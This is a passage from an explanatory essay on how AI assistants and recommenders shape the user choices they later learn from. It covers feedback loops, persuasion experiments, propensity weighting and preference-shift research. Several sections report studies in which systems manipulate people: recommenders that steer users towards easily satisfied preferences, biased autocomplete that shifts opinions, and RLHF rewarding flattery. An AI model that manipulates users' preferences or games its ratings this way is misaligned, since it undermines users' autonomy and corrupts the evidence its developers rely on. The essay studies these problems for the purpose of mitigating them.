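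The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson offered a more modest defence in 2009. They argued that satisfying a preference doesn't in itself make someone better off, but that people's preferences are good evidence of what would benefit them when they are well informed and have their own interests in mind. This seems the best defence for a developer to rely on, because it allows some choices to be much better evidence than others. Marta's 46 short replies are good evidence that she wanted something she could check quickly, but poor evidence about how she wanted to treat her tenants, because the assistant never offered her a considerate reply that was also accurate.

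## How a system's own suggestions shape the choices it learns from

Marta's record contained no considerate and accurate replies because her assistant wrote all the drafts she chose from. The problem gets worse once the assistant starts acting on its conclusions. Suppose that after recording "prefers brevity", it offers a long draft with only one message in ten. When it offers both, it puts the short one on top and highlights it. After a year of short replies, Marta has come to find long ones fussy.

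Each of these changes affects her record in a different way:

| Effect | What happens to Marta | What the assistant infers | What she would choose if it later offered good drafts of both lengths, in random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited exposure | She rarely sees a long draft | Almost nothing new about long drafts, however many messages she sends | The same as before |
| Momentary tilt | She sends the highlighted draft slightly more often | A stronger preference for short drafts than she has | The same as before |
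| Induced preference change | She now wants shorter replies | Her current preference, but not what caused it | Short drafts more often than before |

An induced preference change occurs when a system's own behaviour changes what a person wants. If an assistant has changed what a user, Marta, wants in this way, its inference accurately describes her today, but her choices don't prove that it had been giving her what she wanted all along.

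### What people never see

A feedback loop forms when a system learns from choices that its earlier suggestions influenced. Cursor's code suggestion model works this way, because each new version trains on programmers' responses to the previous one.

When an assistant learns from responses to its own suggestions, one chance rejection can cause a permanent error. Suppose a user likes friendly and formal drafts equally and accepts 90% of each. The assistant tries each style once, then always offers the one with the higher acceptance rate. There is a 9% chance that she accepts the friendly draft and rejects the formal one. The acceptance rate for formal drafts is then zero and the rate for friendly drafts stays above zero, so she never sees a formal draft again. A hundred messages later, the log contains about 90 accepted friendly drafts and no accepted formal ones. The reverse is equally likely,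 so 18% of such users end up with logs that suggest a strong preference they don't have.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such loops in a community of 100 users. Ten new items appeared at each step, and every user picked one. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplied the appeal of the item in position n by n^(−0.8), so a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

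The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how far their choices overlapped. Some overlap is desirable because similar people like similar things, so they compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations based on everyone's true tastes. When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When it retrained at every step, the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they picked. This happened with all four realistic recommenders, but not with one that recommended items at random. Users who got less enjoyment generally had more overlap with their nearest neighbour.

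Chaney and colleagues kept every user's tastes fixed in their simulation, so all the extra similarity in users' clicks came from limited exposure and list position. Someone who saw only the clicks could easily conclude that the users' preferences were converging. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that users never close the app.

The same feedback loop makes it less informative to test a model by having it predict choices withheld from its training data. Chaney and colleagues point out that people also made those choices while using the old recommender, so the test favours new recommenders that resemble the old one.

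People with unusual tastes may be especially likely to miss out on content they like. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a platform that tries to give everyone what they like but has only a noisy measurement of each person's taste. Suppose 10% of users want niche content and 90% want mainstream content. If the measurement error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the distance between the two groups, the best policy gives niche content to only about 6% of users. If the standard deviation equals that distance, the best policy gives it to fewer than 1%. This happens without any bias against the minority, because when a measurement is unreliable, the sensible guess is that the user belongs to the larger group.

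Other kinds of error can have the opposite effect. Haupt proves that the share of users who receive niche content can be anywhere from zero to twice the true share of niche users, depending on the error. It is highest when the platform recognizes every niche user but mistakes one in nine mainstream users for niche users. He also states a theorem that the share can't exceed the true one if the errors are symmetric between the groups, but this doesn't hold in general. For example, if 10% of users are niche and the platform identifies members of both groups correctly 95% of the time, it will give niche content to 9.5% of users correctly and 4.5% by mistake, a total of 14%. The model covers a single round of recommendations. If the rounds were repeated, a niche user who receives only mainstream content would have no chance to correct the platform's guess by clicking on something else.

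### Why options that always appear together teach little

People often need to try something before they know whether they like it, so a system's suggestions also affect what they can learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. She tries bundles of goods, notices how satisfied she is with each, and estimates the value of each good by least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data.

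For example, an assistant might follow every meeting with a summary and a to-do list. The user is pleased with the package but can't tell which part she values. Suppose she has twelve experiences, and her satisfaction varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The standard errors of her estimates depend on how the assistant presented the two parts:

| Twelve experiences | Value of each part | Value of both together | Difference between the parts |
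| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten with both parts, one with each part alone | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| Six with each part alone | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

She learns a lot about the package from the ten times she had both parts together, but all she knows about which part is better comes from the two times she had one part alone.

In the model, her estimate for one output can also change when she sees only the other. Suppose that after the ten joint experiences and two separate ones, she gets another summary alone, and it is 1 point better than she expected. Her estimate for the summary rises by 0.34, and her estimate for the to-do list falls by 0.31, although she hasn't seen a new list. The list's estimate falls because she already had a good idea of what the two were worth together, and now attributes more of that value to the summary.

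Mistakes can also cancel out. If she overrates the list by 2 points and underrates the summary by 2, the package will, on average, be as good as she expects, so she will have no reason to revise either estimate. Della Lena and colleagues show that a company that knew its customers' mistakes could design bundles to preserve them. A company without that knowledge could still slow learning by repeating the most common combinations, or speed it up by showing combinations that break the usual pattern. For bundles of equal overall size, showing each option alone and equally often gives the lowest total error.

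Bundling can also help people discover things. In the paper's example, many people bought Microsoft Office mainly for Word, and the bundle gave them a reason to try Excel and PowerPoint.

People don't run least squares on their memories, and the paper reports no experiment with people. But a developer who fits a personal reward model to the same user's ratings faces the same gap in the evidence. The paper's model also shows that people's choices can shift while their tastes stay the same, because they are still finding out what they like. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the inconsistency that psychologists attribute to constructed preferences.

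### A push at the moment of choice

Even when people see all the options, the way a system presents them can affect what they pick. The logit model can represent this with an extra term, t, for the advantage that highlighting or position gives to option A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B + t))).

If Marta likes two drafts equally and highlighting is worth 0.5, she sends the highlighted one 62% of the time. A model without t would infer that she prefers it by 0.5. If she actually prefers the other draft by 0.3, she still sends the highlighted one 55% of the time, so the model wrongly infers that she prefers the highlighted one. As long as the assistant always highlights the short draft, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong estimate but won't correct it.

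The predicted ratings a recommender displays can also shift people's own ratings. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt and colleagues showed people false ratings presented as a recommender's predictions, and people's own ratings of TV shows and jokes moved towards them. The false ratings acted as anchors, much as the digits of a social security number did when students priced wine and chocolates.

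A recommender gets misleading feedback when its predictions anchor users' ratings. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars on her own, but the site predicts 5, and seeing that prediction moves her rating a quarter of the way towards it. She gives the film 3.5 stars. The site records an error of 1.5 stars instead of 2, so its prediction looks more accurate than it was. The site then trains on a rating half a star too high.

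In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of an AI summary has a similar effect. Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of a product's customer reviews. The researchers asked 278 people in the United States to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, as if buying them for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers edited each Amazon summary into a favourable and an unfavourable version that covered the same features.

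On average, people's attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale. The researchers' fitted model implies that the shift depended heavily on when the summary appeared and what it said:

| Position of the AI summary | Shift towards a favourable summary | Shift towards an unfavourable summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the customer reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| After the customer reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

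Unfavourable summaries may have had more effect partly because people who already liked a product from its description had more room to move down the scale than up.

The customer reviews shifted people's ratings about equally whether they were read before or after the summary. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, ratings moved further towards the reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that whatever people read first anchors their judgement, and that only reviews can overcome this anchoring. But they measured the shift immediately after each source. Even without anchoring, a sensible reader would shift more after the first source than after the second, because she has less information to weigh the first against. A direct test would compare the final ratings of people who read the same material in different orders.

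Participants also ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases, the summary had changed a participant's intention to buy more than the reviews had, but the participant ranked the reviews higher. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. This suggests that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them, so asking them which source they relied on wouldn't fully reveal that effect. The analysis was exploratory, though, and "helpful" doesn't quite mean "influential", since a harsh summary can put someone off a camera even if she thinks the reviews told her more.

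The effect may be smaller in practice, since nobody in the study spent money and Amazon's actual summaries are more measured than the edited ones. But if it is real, a shop that put a harsh summary at the top of a page could mistake the lost sales for a lack of interest in cameras.

### Compliance, learning and persuasion

Some suggestions influence people's choices only while they are shown, but others may change what people want afterwards. Distinguishing three responses helps to tell whether a suggestion has changed what someone wants.

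Compliance means going along with a suggestion without changing one's mind, as when Marta sends the highlighted draft to save time. Learning means changing one's mind because of relevant information or experience, as she might if she found that tenants answer short emails faster. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, means changing one's mind because of how the suggestion presents the matter, for example through repetition or by leaving out the other side. Learning and persuasion both affect later choices, but a developer has much less reason to worry about a preference that came from learning.

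*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that distinguishes complying with an AI from changing one's mind. In each of 300 rounds, people judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of the time when it matched.

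These changes might be only compliance, but people gave their first answer in each round before seeing the AI's, so a drift in first answers would mean their own judgement had shifted. The researchers report that interacting with a biased AI increased people's bias. The experiment concerned faces rather than preferences, but the same design would work for drafts. An assistant that recorded only what people finally sent couldn't distinguish compliance from a real change.

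### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The most direct evidence that AI suggestions can change people's views comes from writing experiments. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers used hidden instructions to make its suggestions favorable to social media in one group and critical of it in the other. They repeated these instructions just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions tended to match the writer's own opinion.

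Independent judges then classified the opinion in each sentence, and the participants completed a survey about social media. The assistant's opinion affected both the writing and the survey answers. AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with its position. Most of those with an assistant didn't notice that it was biased.

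People may have written what the assistant suggested only because accepting a suggestion is easier than composing a sentence. This is a less likely explanation for their survey answers, because the survey contained no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also placed other questions between the writing and the main survey question, to make people less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because they deliberately chose a strongly biased assistant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

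In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two further experiments, with more than 2,500 participants in total, on topics including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That average could mean that half of them moved by one point, or that a few changed sides completely. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

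The researchers also told participants, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Knowing that a suggestion is biased therefore does not seem to be enough for people to discount its influence.

Some of the change in participants' views may have come from learning. One suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which a participant may not have considered before. But the assistant gave arguments for only one side, and someone who learns only from those can end up with a less accurate view than she started with. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that biased suggestions had a stronger effect than pre-written arguments. If participants had only been learning from the arguments,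 it's not obvious why autocomplete would have changed their views more.

The researchers suggest that people came to believe the biased views because they had written those views themselves. This can't easily explain why opinions also shifted among participants who accepted none of the suggestions, unless those people put the suggested ideas into their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how biased suggestions introduce new ideas into people's writing. People who rejected every suggestion may also have differed from the other participants from the start, so their shift is weaker evidence than the overall comparison between randomly assigned groups.

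Whether or not the writers changed their minds, their essays are unreliable evidence of their preferences, because a profile built from them would partly describe opinions the assistant had suggested. If the assistant then used that profile to choose its next suggestions, it would push further in the same direction. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, which would also give an assistant better evidence of what he thinks.

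### How long the changes last

The evidence for lasting change is much weaker than the evidence for an immediate shift. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the writing task. AIhub reported that the team was still investigating how long the effect lasted in 2023, and the news reports on the 2026 experiments describe no later follow-up. A single session can't show whether a half-point shift would disappear by the next morning or grow if someone wrote with the same assistant every day. These experiments also measured opinions on public issues, so it is uncertain whether a year of short drafts would change how Marta likes to write to her tenants.

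Theoretical models can describe change over longer periods, but only by assuming how people respond. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent a person's opinion as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Each time she reads a recommended article, her new opinion is

a × original opinion + b × current opinion + (1 − a − b) × article's opinion.

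Suppose a and b are both 0.3. Someone who starts at −1 and keeps reading articles at 1 moves to −0.2 after the first article and 0.04 after the second, and eventually settles at about 0.14, going from strong opposition to slight support. If she stops reading, her opinion moves back toward −1, halving the remaining distance at every step.

She goes back because the equation assumes that her original opinion always influences her. An equation without that assumption could make the change permanent, and the paper has no data from real people to show which equation is more realistic.

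Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use the model to show that people can limit the drift by clicking less when they notice their opinions changing. The platform's record would then be misleading again, because someone who skips articles to protect her opinions produces the same log as someone who finds them boring. The strategy also depends on people noticing the influence, and most participants in the 2023 writing experiment didn't notice it.

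## Separating a person's preferences from the system's influence

If Marta's assistant showed her short drafts much more often than long ones, a developer can correct for the imbalance by reweighting her log, provided that the assistant sometimes showed long drafts and recorded how likely it was to show them. But if the assistant has changed what Marta wants, reweighting won't reveal what she would have wanted otherwise. For that, the developer needs a comparison with people the assistant didn't influence, or a model of how people's preferences change.

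### Inverse propensity weighting

An option's propensity is the probability that the person gets to respond to it. Inverse propensity weighting divides each response by that probability, so that responses to rarely shown options count for more. Suppose a system answers a user's questions in 1,000 sessions:

| Answer | Times shown | Times accepted | Probability of appearing | Accepted ÷ probability |
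| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 900 | 450 | 0.9 | 500 |
| Detailed | 100 | 70 | 0.1 | 700 |

In the raw counts, the user accepted 450 short answers and 70 detailed ones. The weighted counts estimate how many answers of each kind the user would have accepted if the system had shown only that kind in all 1,000 sessions. They are higher for detailed answers, at 700 compared with 500 for short ones.

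Comparing the acceptance rates, 50% and 70%, would give the same result here. Weighting is needed when the probability of showing each answer depends on the situation. Suppose half of 1,000 sessions are on a phone, where the system shows the short answer 90% of the time, and half are at a desk, where it shows the detailed answer 90% of the time. The user accepts 80% of short answers and 90% of detailed ones on her phone, and 30% and 40% at her desk. She is more likely to accept a detailed answer in both places, but her overall acceptance rates are 75% for short answers and 45% for detailed ones. Weighting gives 360/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 550 for short answers and 45/0.1 + 180/0.9 = 650 for detailed ones, which restores the correct order.

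This works only if every option had some chance of appearing in every kind of session and the developer knows those chances. If the developer in the first example wrongly thought detailed answers had a 20% chance of appearing, the estimate would fall from 700 to 350 and short answers would seem better. The chances must also account for anything that affected both what the system showed and what the user accepted, such as whether she was on her phone. Finally, her response to an answer must not depend on how the system chose it.

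Weighting also makes estimates less certain. Each accepted detailed answer counts as ten, so the standard error is about 81 for detailed answers but 17 for short ones. The difference of 200 has a rough 95% interval of 30 to 370. If the system had shown detailed answers only 1% of the time, each acceptance would count as 100 and the standard error would be about 264.

Part of this uncertainty comes from chance variation in how often an option appears. If the system happened to show 120 detailed answers and the user accepted 84, the estimate would rise to 840, although she still accepted 70% of them. A self-normalized version divides this estimate by the total weight of the answers shown, 1,200, which gives 70%. Self-normalizing reduces the standard error in the original example from 81 to about 46, but it generally introduces a small bias.

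If the system never showed an option, there are no responses to weight. Marta never saw a draft that was both considerate and accurate, so her log can't be used to estimate how often she would have sent one.

### Tests with films, songs and coats

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) adapted this kind of weighting, which statisticians had long used for surveys and medical data, to recommender systems trained on ratings. People mostly rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are missing more often than high ones.

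To test the method, the researchers filled the gaps in a set of 100,000 film ratings with estimates, then hid 95% of the completed table, hiding low ratings most often. They used the rest to judge several deliberately flawed predictors. Two of these were correct except that they gave five stars to some films whose true rating was lower:

| Films wrongly given five stars | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
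| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimates favoured the worse predictor because the visible data contained very few one-star ratings.

Weighting also improved predictions on real data. Schnabel and colleagues trained a recommender on songs that Yahoo users had chosen to rate, then tested it on songs picked at random for some of the same users. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a similar test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

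The researchers had to estimate the probability that a Yahoo user would rate a given song, because nobody had set it. They did so using a small sample of the randomly picked songs. In the film simulation, using even poor estimates was no worse than making no correction. But in that simulation the chance of seeing a rating depended only on the rating itself, as their estimation method assumed. In real life it may also depend on things the system can't observe, such as a friend's recommendation. Researchers are still working on these problems. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) addresses hidden causes, and *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) concerns similar corrections for ranking systems.

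### What random exposure costs

A developer can avoid estimating the probabilities by having the system choose at random in some sessions and record the odds. The harm to the user depends on how much worse the random option is. If she would have accepted 30% of detailed answers and 50% of short ones, showing her 100 detailed answers would have given her 20 fewer useful answers. In the original example, the experiment showed that she preferred detailed answers, and showing them in the other 900 sessions would have given her 180 more useful answers.

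Acceptance rates don't measure how bad a mistake can be. Marta loses a few seconds to an unsuitable draft, but an unsuitable insurance policy could cost her thousands of pounds. The developer should therefore randomize only among acceptable options, though this limits how much can be learned from the experiment.

Randomizing the presentation is usually easier, and it can separate a preference from the effect of highlighting. In the earlier example, Marta slightly preferred the long draft but sent the short one 55% of the time when the assistant highlighted it. If the assistant highlighted the long one instead, she would send the short one 31% of the time. The log odds of her sending the short draft are 0.2 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Their midpoint, −0.3, is her preference, and half the distance between them, 0.5, is the effect of highlighting.

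### When the person has changed

Now suppose that after a year of mostly short answers, the user accepts 65% of short answers and 45% of detailed ones. With the same exposure as before, the weighted counts are 650 and 450. These correctly estimate what she would accept now, but weighting adjusts only for which answers appeared, not for any effect they had on her preferences. Comparison with the earlier log shows that her preference has reversed, but the system may not be the cause, since she may have changed jobs or learned the subject.

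A developer can measure the system's average effect by using a hold-out group. The developer randomly chooses some users to receive short and long answers equally often for a year, then gives everyone the same balanced choice. If 62% of 500 ordinary users and 50% of 500 hold-out users choose the short answer, the system has raised that share by about 12 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 6 to 18. This doesn't identify which users changed, and some may have changed in the opposite direction. The hold-out users also go without a personalized service for the year.

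*Constructive Alignment* cites a stronger version of this experiment, in which randomly chosen people deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They consumed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. But a system may still influence people in a hold-out group through friends who use it.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, similarly define commercial influence on an AI assistant's answers as the difference between what happens with and without the intervention. A developer can measure the effect on how often a sponsor's product appears by running the assistant on the same prompts with and without the sponsor's instructions. Long-term changes in users' preferences are harder to measure because the same person can't be observed both with and without the intervention over the same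 period. Qiu and Mei argue that frameworks for detecting and measuring this kind of influence are still missing.

### Forecasting and penalizing change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose forecasting a recommender's effect on people before releasing it. They train a model on records of what past users saw and picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a logit-type choice model predicts her next pick. To test a new recommender, they let it produce a list, simulate the user's pick, add both to her history and repeat.

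They compare the forecast with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts. For each baseline, they calculate how much she would have valued the items she picked if she had held those preferences. They train a penalized recommender to score well on both baselines and on her current preferences, with equal weight on all three.

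They tested this on simulated users:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Considers only the next pick, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead moved users toward preferences that made them more predictable and easier to satisfy. It scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its recommendations had no value or negative value when judged by either baseline. The penalty prevented most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the score for current preferences fell by about 30%.

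The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and its users drifted toward whichever preferences were convenient, so the results don't show how much real recommenders change people. The learned model also underestimated the problem, giving one unpenalized recommender a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, though it still ranked the penalized version higher.

Neither baseline represents a life without influence. Random recommendations expose people to whatever the catalogue contains, and a penalty based on initial preferences also discourages welcome changes. If a recommendation leads someone to discover that she loves Ottoman history, it may have no value when judged by her initial preferences.

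### Which self's preferences count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined which preferences an AI system should satisfy if it can change them. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change her state. An action can therefore be bad according to her current reward function but good according to the one she would have afterwards.

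In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores 100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the total is positive from the third step onwards, and a system that maximizes it will convert him. Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories before he is converted, and always to show them afterwards.

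The paper compares eight ways to score a system's actions:

| Preferences used to score the system | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence she ends up approving of |
| The person's at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
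| Her current ones, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Her current ones, ignoring all later steps | Can still reward clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

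An assistant that follows a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The last option in the table, the researchers' own proposal, lets a system influence someone only if every version of her that could result would consider the system at least as good as no system. This would allow a tutor to change a student's tastes if she would approve both before and after. Bob's two possible selves disagree about every exposure, so the system must do nothing.

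The numbers aren't enough to decide which self should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if we tell a different story about the same model, such as one in which Bob dreads his first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Most people would trust the pianist's judgement more than the conspiracy theorist's, but their reasons come from outside the model. The paper suggests that there may be no single correct objective, though people often help each other through such changes in acceptable ways.

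### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting influence instead of trying to eliminate it. At each time t, a developer measures the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline. The system must satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B limits the total influence over time, and δ limits the distance at any one time. Suppose a user would choose short drafts 50% of the time under the baseline, but with the assistant she chooses them 52%, 55%, 59% and 64% of the time over four months. The distances from the baseline are 2, 5, 9 and 14 percentage points. With B = 25 and δ = 10, the assistant stays within both limits for three months and exceeds both in the fourth.

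In the paper, δ is meant to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump of 9 points. A small, permanent change of 2 points would use up 24 points of the budget in a year and eventually exceed any fixed budget. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system that was equally likely to push someone 20 points in either direction would seem to have no influence.

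The proposal doesn't specify the budget, the measure of distance or the baseline. The paper suggests that the baseline for an educational tool could be a human tutor rather than no intervention. It also describes a no-intervention baseline as inadequate when a person's existing path involves something like addiction, where help may require a large change. Under a separate rule, the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would restrict persuasion by misinformation even when the resulting change was small. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test these limits.

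### When users try to influence the system

All these methods treat a person's behaviour as a response to what the system shows her, but people also act to change what it will show them next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a naive user, who does whatever is best for her at the moment, from a strategic one, who also considers future recommendations. Someone may enjoy a cat video but expect that watching it will fill her feed with cats. If watching is worth 1 to her but she expects it to bring five unwanted videos worth −0.5 each, she is better off scrolling past. The platform then records a lack of interest in a video she would have enjoyed.

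The researchers built a music player and used it to test this with 750 people. They promised half the participants personalized recommendations at the end and told the other half only that their behaviour would help to learn people's music preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time.

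Participants might have pressed the buttons more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues argue against this as the main explanation, because the promise of recommendations also changed people's behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms, for example by ignoring content they liked, using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

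People may also click less to protect their opinions, which a platform can mistake for boredom. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add a social network to their model of this behaviour. A user's opinions can shift even if she stops clicking, because she hears from friends who keep clicking.

Other users act on behalf of strangers. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some readers on TikTok, for example, organized to promote books by marginalized authors. The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a book-reviewing site. In the simulation, fans of popular books added niche titles to their shelves, which improved recommendations for readers who wanted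 those titles and barely affected overall accuracy. A reader who joins such a campaign may be acting on a value, such as fairness to neglected authors, while the site records a taste for those authors' books.

Strategic behaviour weakens revealed preference as evidence because a person with the same tastes will act differently if the algorithm changes, or even if her beliefs about it change. Propensity weighting can't correct for this. If someone skips cat videos to keep them out of her feed, giving her skips more weight strengthens the wrong conclusion that she dislikes them. Random exposure doesn't help either if she thinks her response will affect later recommendations.

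This evidence comes from recommender systems, and people may behave differently with AI assistants. But a ChatGPT user who knows that it saves memories has a similar reason to avoid mentioning a passing interest. A developer could ask for some ratings that won't affect future answers, though people might take less care over them. The developer could also let users say directly how much of something they want, so that someone who likes the occasional cat video doesn't have to hide that preference.
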